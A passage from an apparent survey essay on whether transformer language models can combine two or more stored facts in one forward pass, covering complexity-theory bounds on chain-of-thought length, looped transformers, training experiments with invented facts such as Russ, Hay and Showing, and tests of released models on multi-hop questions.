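For longer chains, Li and colleagues make each token the output of one logic gate. Each position has a label that identifies the next gate and the two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the rest of the layer computes the gate. The result is fed back in as a token, so the model can use all its layers again for the next gate. A chain of $T$ tokens can therefore simulate any circuit of about $T$ gates, whatever its depth.

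Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which takes more ingenuity because a transformer has no tape to write on. The generated tokens record what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol at the machine's current tape position, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then. The transformer therefore reconstructs the part of the tape it needs at each step, without storing the tape itself anywhere in the text.

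With polynomially many intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve problems that look a lot like reasoning. One example is deciding whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. This problem is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so a transformer can solve it without intermediate tokens only if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains every polynomial-time problem. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another, which is like asking whether a series of one-premise rules leads from A to B. A transformer can solve this problem with a chain whose length grows with the square of the input's length.

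All of these constructions idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights by hand, spread attention evenly over the top-scoring positions, prevent each position from attending to itself, and slightly generalise the usual step that rescales vectors. Their upper bounds hold without these idealisations. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every length.

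The same theorems set minimum lengths for chains. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, the permutation problem needs more than $c \log n$ tokens for every constant $c$. The bound $t^2 + n^2$ implies that a problem requiring $n^3$ steps on any Turing machine needs at least roughly $n^{1.5}$ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal apply the bound to context-free languages, whose grammars allow nested structure. A linear chain can't handle all of these languages unless some method parses them in about $n^2$ steps. The best general method they cite takes $n^{\omega}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts OpenAI's November 2026 proof that $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$, which means that this method cannot reach $n^2$.

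At constant precision, one can derive a minimum chain length without any conjecture, for example for the odd-or-even problem. A constant-depth circuit without MAJORITY gates can try every possible chain of $T$ tokens, using a number of copies of the transformer exponential in $T$. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that such circuits need a size exponential in a power of $n$ to solve this problem, so $T$ must be at least a power of $n$, with a smaller exponent for deeper networks. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite work by Bavandpour and colleagues, who calculate minimum chain lengths for a range of problems in transformers with hard attention, where only the top-scoring positions count.

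### Composing functions that the prompt supplies

The permutation result depends on a conjecture, but there is a limit on a simpler kind of composition that does not. A prompt might list a desk for each of $n$ employees and a telephone extension for each of $n$ desks, then ask for one employee's extension. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved by counting bits that a single-layer transformer must get some such questions wrong if the lists are long enough.

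The last token names the employee. In the only layer, each attention head condenses the desk-to-extension list into a weighted sum of $d$ numbers, plus the total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, everything the last position learns about that list fits into $H(d+1)p$ bits. These bits can't depend on which desk the employee has, because that fact sits at another position and nothing has moved between positions yet. Now keep the name and the desk-to-extension list the same, and change only the employee's desk. From the same bits, the network has to produce each of the $n$ extensions in turn, so the bits must encode the entire list. There are $n^n$ possible lists, which means that

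$$H(d+1)p \;\geq\; n \log_2 n.$$

A layer with 32 heads, each passing on 128 16-bit numbers, can pass on about 66,000 bits in total, so it must fail on some lists of about 5,400 desks.

With two layers, the last position can fetch the desk in the first layer and use it to fetch the extension in the second. For deeper networks, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou rely on unproved conjectures from complexity theory to argue that transformers cannot solve larger compositional tasks. Chen, Peng and Wu later proved a limit without such conjectures. For every fixed number of layers, they construct a composition task that a network of that depth can solve only if its width grows as a power of the input length. One more layer or a chain of thought makes the task far easier.

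These unconditional bounds do not separate $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$ because they apply to narrower networks. The theorem about permutations allows the width to grow as any power of $n$, and nobody knows how to rule out a shortcut in networks that wide. The result of Chen, Peng and Wu also requires that positions cannot attend to later ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar bound for transformers that attend in both directions would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough because the usual proof techniques fail for those circuits.

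The desk example resembles a two-hop question, but its facts are in the prompt. A model that answers the *Imagine* question takes both facts from its weights, which are the same for every prompt. The counting argument doesn't apply to facts stored there.

### Whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$

If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ were equal, some fixed-depth transformer could compose any list of permutations without writing intermediate tokens, and the argument that intermediate steps are unavoidable would lose its standard example. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is an open question whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. A proof that the two classes differ would have settled that question, so none existed by August 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which bases a hardness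 result on the gap between constant and logarithmic depth, also describes the separation as widely believed but unproven.

Progress on such questions has been slow. Separating the classes requires proving that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains a problem that no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for depth three. For depth two, the best bound stayed below $n^2$ gates for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved one above $n^2$ in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

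In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of results in complexity theory that few people had expected soon, including $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NP}$. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow judges that the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and that $\mathsf{P}$ versus $\mathsf{NP}$ is still far from being solved. A day later, Aaronson wrote that a proof of $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NP}$ now felt close. Neither mentions a separation of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NP}$ would not imply one.

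I would still bet on the conjecture, but wide belief in it is weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, another conjecture, about how long it takes to solve certain logical puzzles. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had derived many other hardness results from that hypothesis.

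### From growing inputs to actual questions

Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem about permutations describes lists that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the length at which any particular model fails. Sixty-four permutations take only six rounds of merging, and a 32-layer network may well have enough layers for that. The theorem also concerns worst cases, so a network that errs on one list in a million counts as failing.

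The theorems therefore don't rule out a direct answer to a two-hop question, which takes two lookups however long the surrounding text is. The same is true for any number of hops fixed in advance. Depth in the complexity theorists' sense becomes an obstacle only when the number of dependent steps grows with the input. If a model has stored both facts about *Imagine* but can't combine them in one pass, the cause must be what it learned or where it stored the facts.

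Even if some setting of a transformer's weights can compute a function, training may not find it. Huang and colleagues study what training finds in a one-layer transformer that learns to track how a series of actions changes a state. They prove that with a chain of thought, gradient descent, the standard training method, learns this task even for rearrangements of five objects, which a transformer that answers directly can't do if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$.

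How far the skill extends beyond the training length depends on the actions. If only one action leads from any given state to any other, the trained network can solve much longer problems. If the actions are rearrangements, it can solve only problems longer by a constant factor, because many different rearrangements move a given object to the same place, and these draw attention away from the relevant part of the text. Training the network on its own longer chains overcomes this limit in stages, each doubling the length it can handle. In the experiments, too, networks trained on short problems stayed nearly perfectly accurate on much longer ones for a simple cyclic group, but did poorly on rearrangements until they had gone through several rounds of self-training.

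These results are about a small network on an artificial task, so they don't settle what a large model learns from ordinary text. But they do show that training can produce chains of the kind that the expressivity proofs only show to be possible.

### Depth without words

Looped transformers gain depth without generating intermediate tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares them with chains of thought using the classes $\mathsf{TC}^k$, which are like $\mathsf{TC}^0$ except that depth may grow in proportion to $(\log n)^k$. A looped transformer with about $(\log n)^k$ loops can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while a chain of thought with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$.

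For the permutation problem, $\log n$ loops are enough, but $\log n$ tokens are not if the conjecture holds. Each loop updates every position, so it can merge all neighbouring pairs of instructions at once, while each token adds only one new value. So the number of loops has to match the depth of a computation, while the number of tokens, at least in the general construction, matches its size.

Xu and Sato trained networks of both kinds on four tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

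| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a path exists in a graph | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Finding the edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On permutations, six loops were enough for a perfect score, which fits the six rounds of merging that 64 permutations require. With four loops or 16 tokens, accuracy was 0.8%, about the same as guessing among 120 arrangements. A loop takes more computation than a token, because it recomputes every position while a token only adds one. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because modern hardware handles parallel work efficiently.

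Chains have an advantage over looped networks when randomness helps. Because sampling is random, a chain can run a randomised algorithm, for instance by testing random candidates to estimate how many solutions a puzzle has. A looped network computes deterministically until it writes its next output token. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of polynomial length can approximate some counts that no looped network can approximate in polynomially many loops, assuming that randomness helps with such counting problems. In an experiment that asked for random colourings of a graph, chains spread their answers more evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped network concentrated on a few.

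So the need to write out intermediate steps comes from the standard transformer architecture rather than the problems themselves. A looped network that composes 64 permutations before it emits a token completes the whole inference in one forward pass, if all its loops count as one pass.

### Producing an answer and checking one

What a single pass can't produce, it may still be able to check. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, and call that choice $F$. Given a question $x$ and a finished chain $y_1, \dots, y_T$, whose last token is the answer, the chain is what the model would have written if

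$$y_{k+1} = F(x, y_1, \dots, y_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1.$$

While writing, the model had to evaluate these equations in order, because each one needs the result of the one before. Once the chain exists, all the inputs are available. In one parallel run over the whole text, the position that holds $y_k$ has access to exactly $x, y_1, \dots, y_k$, so it computes the same prediction as the pass that originally wrote $y_{k+1}$. The run therefore recomputes all $T$ steps in the depth of a single pass.

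Comparing each prediction with the actual next token adds only a small constant number of layers. The position that holds $y_k$ can't attend to $y_{k+1}$, because attention only runs backwards. But the position that holds $y_{k+1}$ can attend to the previous position, retrieve the prediction made there and compare it with its own token. In another layer, the last position can check for a mismatch anywhere in the chain. The total depth is still fixed, so checking is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even when no fixed-depth transformer could compute the answer directly from the question.

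You can see this with permutations, without any network. If you have a thousand instructions and the row after each, you can give each line to a different friend with a copy of the 14,400-entry table. They can all check their lines at the same time, and if every line is right, so is the last row. But if you have only the instructions, the friends can't all start on their own lines, because only the first knows which row to start from.

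The circuit that tries all chains of length $\log n$ relies on this kind of check, and it can find the right chain because there are few enough candidates to check every one. For 64 permutations with a row after each, there are $120^{64}$ possible chains, or about $10^{133}$, which is far too many to try even though each check is still shallow.

The check confirms only that the network would have written the chain, so it doesn't catch a mistake that the network always makes at some step. If the tokens were sampled at random, the checker can recompute each token's probability but can't confirm that the sampler had to pick that token. The checker is also a modified network that someone would have to build or train, so an existing model doesn't automatically check its own chains this way.

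Even so, the possibility limits what the theorems can establish about where an inference takes place, because they concern a pass that starts from the question alone. A pass over the finished text can repeat every step, as in the *Imagine* example, using the starting points that earlier passes supplied. Its input includes the question, every intermediate result and the answer, whereas neither clerk in the letting agency had all of these. With a few more layers, it could verify that each result follows from what came before.

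## Experiments that train models on separate facts and test whether they combine them

Whether a model can answer a two-hop question directly depends on its training, since depth alone does not prevent it. Experimenters can control that training, so they teach a model two facts separately, check that it can recall each one, and then ask a question that needs both.

These experiments use facts about invented people, so the answers cannot have appeared in the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training on an enormous body of text. With real facts, a model that names Yoko Ono straight away may have been trained on the *Imagine* question itself, or on a page that mentions both the song and Ono. Filters like the one that Biran and colleagues applied catch some of these cases, but nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for the rest.

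### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, further training models that were already finished. The models were the small open models Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

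For every triplet, the training data contained two one-hop questions, one about the marriage and one about the birthplace. For 450 triplets, it also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), once with a direct answer and once with the reasoning written out, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the one-hop questions and then tested on the two-hop questions. Each question-and-answer pair appeared in 30 paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

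All four models recalled the single facts well and could answer the 243 test questions well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they performed at chance. Accuracy alone could hide partial success, since a model might have made "Showing" more probable without ranking it first. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the right city, which was about the same as that of a city taken at random from another test question.

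This makes it unlikely that these models had already reached the answer internally and that the written steps only accompanied it. If the network had linked Russ to Showing before it wrote "Hay", some trace of Showing should have appeared when it had to answer at once. The case resembles the letting agency, where one clerk passed a tenant's name to another, except that each clerk lacked one of the facts. Every forward pass runs on the same weights, which hold both facts, but the model had no way to combine them when it answered directly.

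Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping the model answer directly. The first addressed the order in which its layers store the facts. If a network stores Hay's birthplace in lower layers than Russ's marriage to Hay, it identifies Hay only after passing the layers that hold the birthplace. Facts would be stored in the wrong order for only about half of all pairs, so this could not explain accuracy at chance, but they tested it anyway. They trained only about the first twelve of Llama's layers on the marriages, only the next twelve on the birthplaces, and all the layers on the two-hop questions. This hardly improved Llama's direct answers.

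They also added a training objective that rewarded the network if its layer-10 vector on the last token describing the spouse resembled or predicted the bridge entity, "Hay". The network learned to do this for the training triplets but not for the test triplets, and direct answers again stayed at chance. Since the network did not reliably represent the bridge entity on the test questions, this result does not show whether it could have used that entity to answer them.

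### When direct answers succeeded

Direct answers were more accurate than chance when Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document. They point out that such a document can teach a model to link Russ directly to Showing, without using Hay. Accuracy fell when they placed facts about other couples between the two facts. With ten other couples it fell to chance, although the right city remained somewhat more probable than a random one. Even the success with three other couples is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a model that remembered only which four cities appeared in Russ's document would guess right one time in four.

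Llama also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the relevant facts among facts about ten other couples. Attention can then reach both facts in the prompt, so the network does not have to retrieve either from its weights.

The most informative success came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets that connected fictional people to real things, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the programming language Scala. They then asked for something the model already knew about the real thing, such as who created Scala. No pretraining document can link this fictional person to Scala's creator, yet direct answers were right about 20% of the time. The model knew the real fact on its own about 65% of the time, so it scored a little under a third of what it would have scored by always combining what it knew. Results varied a lot between topics. (One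 dataset gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, which a model might guess from the surname.)

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the bridge entity's two roles. "Hay" is an output when the model learns about Russ's marriage and an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. The vector that makes a network write a name may not be one it can use to look something up. Writing the name avoids the problem because "Hay" then enters as an ordinary input. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why the mixed case works, but it could be because pretraining text must have used "Scala" in both roles many times.

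### Long training and the facts it leaves out

A few months earlier, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had trained a small network from scratch and obtained direct two-hop answers from it. The network had eight layers and followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It learned 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities and many two-hop answers derived from those facts.

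After about 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised its training data but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about fifty times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these questions correctly. Researchers use the term grokking for improvement that comes long after a network has fitted its training data.

They explain it by how much the network has to store. The training set in this experiment had more than 270,000 two-hop answers, 7.2 for every single fact used in them. A network can memorise all of these answers, or it can store each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for use as a first hop and once in the upper layers for use as a second. Storing the facts this way takes no more than 80,000 entries. In the long run, training tends to favour the solution that stores less, partly because it penalises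 large weights. If this explanation is right, networks should generalise sooner when they have more two-hop examples per fact, and they did. At 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished memorising. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also doubts that long training is essential. It finds that networks follow the same internal route on familiar facts before and after grokking, and that the extra training mainly fits memorised facts into that route.

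Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop examples. The network learned each of these facts but never combined them, even after two million steps. The storage account predicts this, because nothing in training rewarded a second copy of a fact that never served as a second hop.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both found that models failed to combine isolated facts, the only kind Balesni and colleagues tested. When Wang and colleagues' network succeeded, it had already practised combining each of the facts with others, though not in that particular pair. Balesni and colleagues also gave their models much less practice, with only one two-hop fact for every two single facts in the 450 practice triplets.

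In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) identified which of the two facts causes models to fail to combine them. They used nearly the same set-up but tested every mix of practised facts, which had appeared in two-hop training examples, and isolated facts, which had not. They also tested a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice. The figures for the looped network are percentages of correct answers for the GPT-2-style version.

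| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped, artificial facts | Looped, real facts in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect after long training | 100 | 100 |
| isolated | practised | improves later | 97 | 98 |
| practised | isolated | near chance | 97 | 79 |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84 | 66 |

An isolated fact can thus serve as the first hop but not, in a standard network, as the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where in the network each lookup happens. When the network answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers carry it to the output. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do for isolated facts. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues show that a linear formula predicts the final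 vector from the middle one almost perfectly for one-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop questions.

They tested the diagnosis by further training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, without two-hop examples. These layers received the network's internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of words. Accuracy on the two failing rows rose substantially. This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues gained nothing from storing the birthplaces in later layers. Those layers had learned to start from the word "Hay", and storing the fact there does not teach them to start from the vector produced by looking up Russ's spouse.

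The same limit appears in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The networks answered up to 97% of one-hop questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, in nine different formats. Accuracy rose to as high as 76% for those people but never exceeded 2% for everyone else. Statements that named the bridge entity helped only when the data also included statements that left it out. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method, so even the 76% may overstate the networks' ability to combine facts.

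### Closing the gap without written steps

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed this failure in a standard transformer by changing only the training data. They trained the network on each single fact a second time, adding a meaningless placeholder token that moved the relation to the position the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. The network then also learned to combine the isolated facts, which had appeared in no two-hop examples.

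Every part of the recipe mattered. If only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network could not combine them, and if the training data contained no two-hop examples, it could not combine any facts. Apparently the practised facts had to link the new format to the skill of combining. The experiment used a small artificial world of 200 entities, so it is unclear how one would apply the recipe to ordinary text. But it shows that the architecture of these networks can combine isolated facts.

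Invented facts rule out a memorised answer, but they do not guarantee that the network went through the bridge entity. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) obtained correct direct answers on isolated facts by adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Its analysis suggests that the networks tend to learn a shortcut from the starting entity to the answer. Venuto and Venuto tried the same addition, without two-hop examples, in their more complicated world, and it did not work.

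Looping does not reliably enable a network to combine separate facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a looped network with only two two-hop sentences for each practised fact, and it correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about isolated facts. They then changed the network so that the second loop received the first loop's result in the form normally used for input words. Two of their three versions became almost perfect when training scored only the final answers. This change does much of what writing out an intermediate step does, but it works inside the network without sampling, and the result can be a blend of several words.

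However, language models learn by predicting every token, and the improvement did not last under that kind of training. In six runs of the most successful version, accuracy on isolated facts peaked at 78% on average and ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the network got worse at combining two facts even though it could still recall each one.

### The price of more hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied what a model needs in order to answer questions with more than two hops. They trained a twelve-layer GPT-2-style network on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions that chained two, three or four of them. The network had to give each answer directly. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that produced more than 80% accuracy on new questions, for a world of 500 people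 and 20 relations.

| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

Each extra hop multiplied the required number of training questions by ten, although the required share of all possible questions halved. Four-hop questions required 2,000,000 examples, and with half as many, accuracy was only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues found that the requirement grew mainly because there were more ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. Training the network on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop reduced the number of four-hop questions required to 100,000, in addition to the easier questions.

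Questions with more hops also needed more layers. In a smaller world, networks reached at least 95% accuracy with three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. With one layer fewer, accuracy fell to 31%, 55% and 83%. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops if the width stays fixed and the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. But for a network of GPT-2's size with 16-bit numbers, their formula requires a second layer only after about 1.2 million hops. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the trend but gives almost no information about how many layers these networks needed.

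A model that writes down each intermediate name only has to answer one-hop questions, however long the chain is, so it doesn't need to have stored four-hop combinations. But the model must learn to write the steps. When Balesni and colleagues omitted answers with written-out steps from the fine-tuning data, Llama became much worse at answering step by step.

### Two facts in plain sight

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether pretraining on ordinary text teaches models to combine facts given in the prompt, so that they need not retrieve any from their weights. The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two trillion tokens, with no later training in following instructions or reasoning. The test prompt has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one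 of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Choosing at random among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time.

When the prompt stated a birth year directly, the models could report it at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, almost all of them scored within five percentage points of chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. If a model either solves a question or picks one of the three years at random, a score of 50% means it solved about one question in four. When Allen-Zhu interspersed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, most of this advantage disappeared. Results were similar with other wordings and other kinds of facts.

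Two layers are enough in theory for a lookup of this kind, and these transformers have 32, so the failure comes from what they learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is about the same size, could do something similar with eleven couples in the prompt. That model had also gone through later training, and its close relative Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about fifteen times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but models seem to learn late to combine two facts, even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple examples of this to the data early in pretraining.

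### From invented facts to released models

These experiments test recall and combination separately, and they establish that a model can have both facts and still fail to combine them. Most of them don't show that the model would succeed over a series of passes. The networks of Wang, Zhang, Karmim, Yao and their colleagues had to answer directly, so their failures show only the limits of one pass. Balesni and colleagues tested both direct answers and answers reached over a series of passes on the same facts. They used GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, so the gap between the two is not confined to toy networks.

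Released models may not have the same gap for facts they learned in the usual way. Pretraining text mentions a famous person in many sentences, sometimes as the answer to one question and sometimes as the starting point of another, and it often combines facts about that person. Few well-known facts are as isolated as Hay's birthplace was. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that happen to share a long document can have the same effect as deliberate two-hop examples, and the identity-bridge experiments suggest that pretraining already supplies something similar to the extra examples used there. Released models do answer many two-hop questions about real facts directly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro directly answered 60% of the two-hop questions it was given. If the training studies are a guide, the gap should be widest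 for facts that a model has rarely seen combined with others, and much narrower for well-known facts such as John Lennon's marriage.

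## Tests of released models on questions that need two or more facts

Researchers had noticed that released models often fail to combine facts before anyone trained models on invented ones to find out why. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities, and also asked each of the two single-hop questions separately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both single questions right:

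$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{number with both single facts and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{number with both single facts right}}.$$

A model with a gap of zero always combines the facts it knows. The GPT-3 models had a gap of about 40%, regardless of size. Larger models knew more single facts and so answered more two-hop questions, but they were no better at combining the facts they knew.

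Many later studies report only overall scores, but you can estimate how often a model had both facts by multiplying its two single-fact scores. A model that has 80% of the facts for each hop should have both facts for about 64% of the questions. With a gap of 40%, it would get 40% of those wrong and answer about 38% of all the questions correctly. The estimate is rough because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure person probably lacks the other too, and because some right answers are lucky guesses.

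### Keeping out shortcuts

With real facts, a model can also get a two-hop question right without combining the two facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could combine her birth year, 1984, with the fact that Los Angeles hosted that year's games. But it could also write "United States" because its training text often mentions that country near her name, or because the United States is a common answer.

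Yang and colleagues left out every question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text. This filter can miss some cases, but it makes it much less likely that a model had memorised the link. They also removed questions that a model could get right by guessing.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models of the time directly answered 80% of the questions for which they knew both facts when the bridge entity was a country (a gap of 20%), but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question (a gap of 95%). One possible reason, given the training experiments, is that networks get more practice from ordinary text at starting a second hop from a country than from a year.

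Balesni and colleagues turned to invented facts because they considered the earlier evidence on released models mixed and inconclusive. In June 2026, Karmim and colleagues still wrote that the gap persists as models get larger and is present in recent frontier models, but they cited tests from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do considerably better.

### Questions built from numbers

Greenblatt tested a range of models in the January 2026 study that found Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions directly. His questions use real facts but link things that people rarely mention together. Each begins with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which somebody died or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The question then uses that number to identify something else, which may be the element with that atomic number,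 the state that was that number in order of joining the union, or the person who won an Oscar or a Nobel Prize that many years after 1900.

One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state that was Nth to join the Union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

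Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions that are almost names. For example, the phrase "17th US president" appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question than a two-hop one.

Without filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. The 60% came from a prompt with filler after the question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

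Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right in Greenblatt's tests. If it always combined them correctly, it should answer about 99% of the two-hop questions. Without written reasoning, it scored below Opus 4's best result of 31%, so it fell short by more than two-thirds of the questions. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly. Missing knowledge therefore explains almost none of this model's failures, and written reasoning corrects nearly all of them.

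Greenblatt gives no such figure for GPT-4. Some of its errors may come from facts it didn't know, so the rise from 9.7% to 46% may overstate how much better models have become at combining facts. The rise also isn't steady, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

At least some models also do better when the facts are better known. On a subset of questions that Greenblatt expected to use more familiar facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively explains the drop by suggesting that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who did not feature in the subset.

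Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be inflated because the model might sometimes have reasoned before answering. Google offers no way to switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, showed it twenty examples of immediate answers, and marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. But he reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and OpenRouter might not always have returned the reasoning text.

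Greenblatt thinks there is less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores much. He allowed at most twenty tokens per reply, which leaves little room for reasoning, and scores hardly changed when he raised the limit. Gemini also failed the four-hop questions, which should have been easy with hidden reasoning. The unusual set-up could equally have lowered its scores.

### A prediction about Euler

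In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He opened two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. One was whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The other was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

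Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the sum in all 128 attempts. Gemini answered the element question correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concludes that the prediction was wrong about both questions, though he concedes that its original wording probably didn't allow the worked examples he gave Gemini.

To find the sum, a network can retrieve both numbers at the same time and then add them, but to name the element, it has to finish the sum before it can start the last lookup. Greenblatt wrote larger sets of both kinds of question, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% of the elements, even when the prompt repeated each problem five times. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, got 89.0% of the sums and 36.0% of the elements. Most of the difficulty comes from having to use one result to start another lookup.

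### When the prompt supplies the facts

That difficulty largely disappears when a model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics prize winners by year. When he repeated the problem and the tables, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Repetition probably helps because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network can't identify the relevant row while processing a table that comes before the question, but it can while processing a second copy that comes after it.

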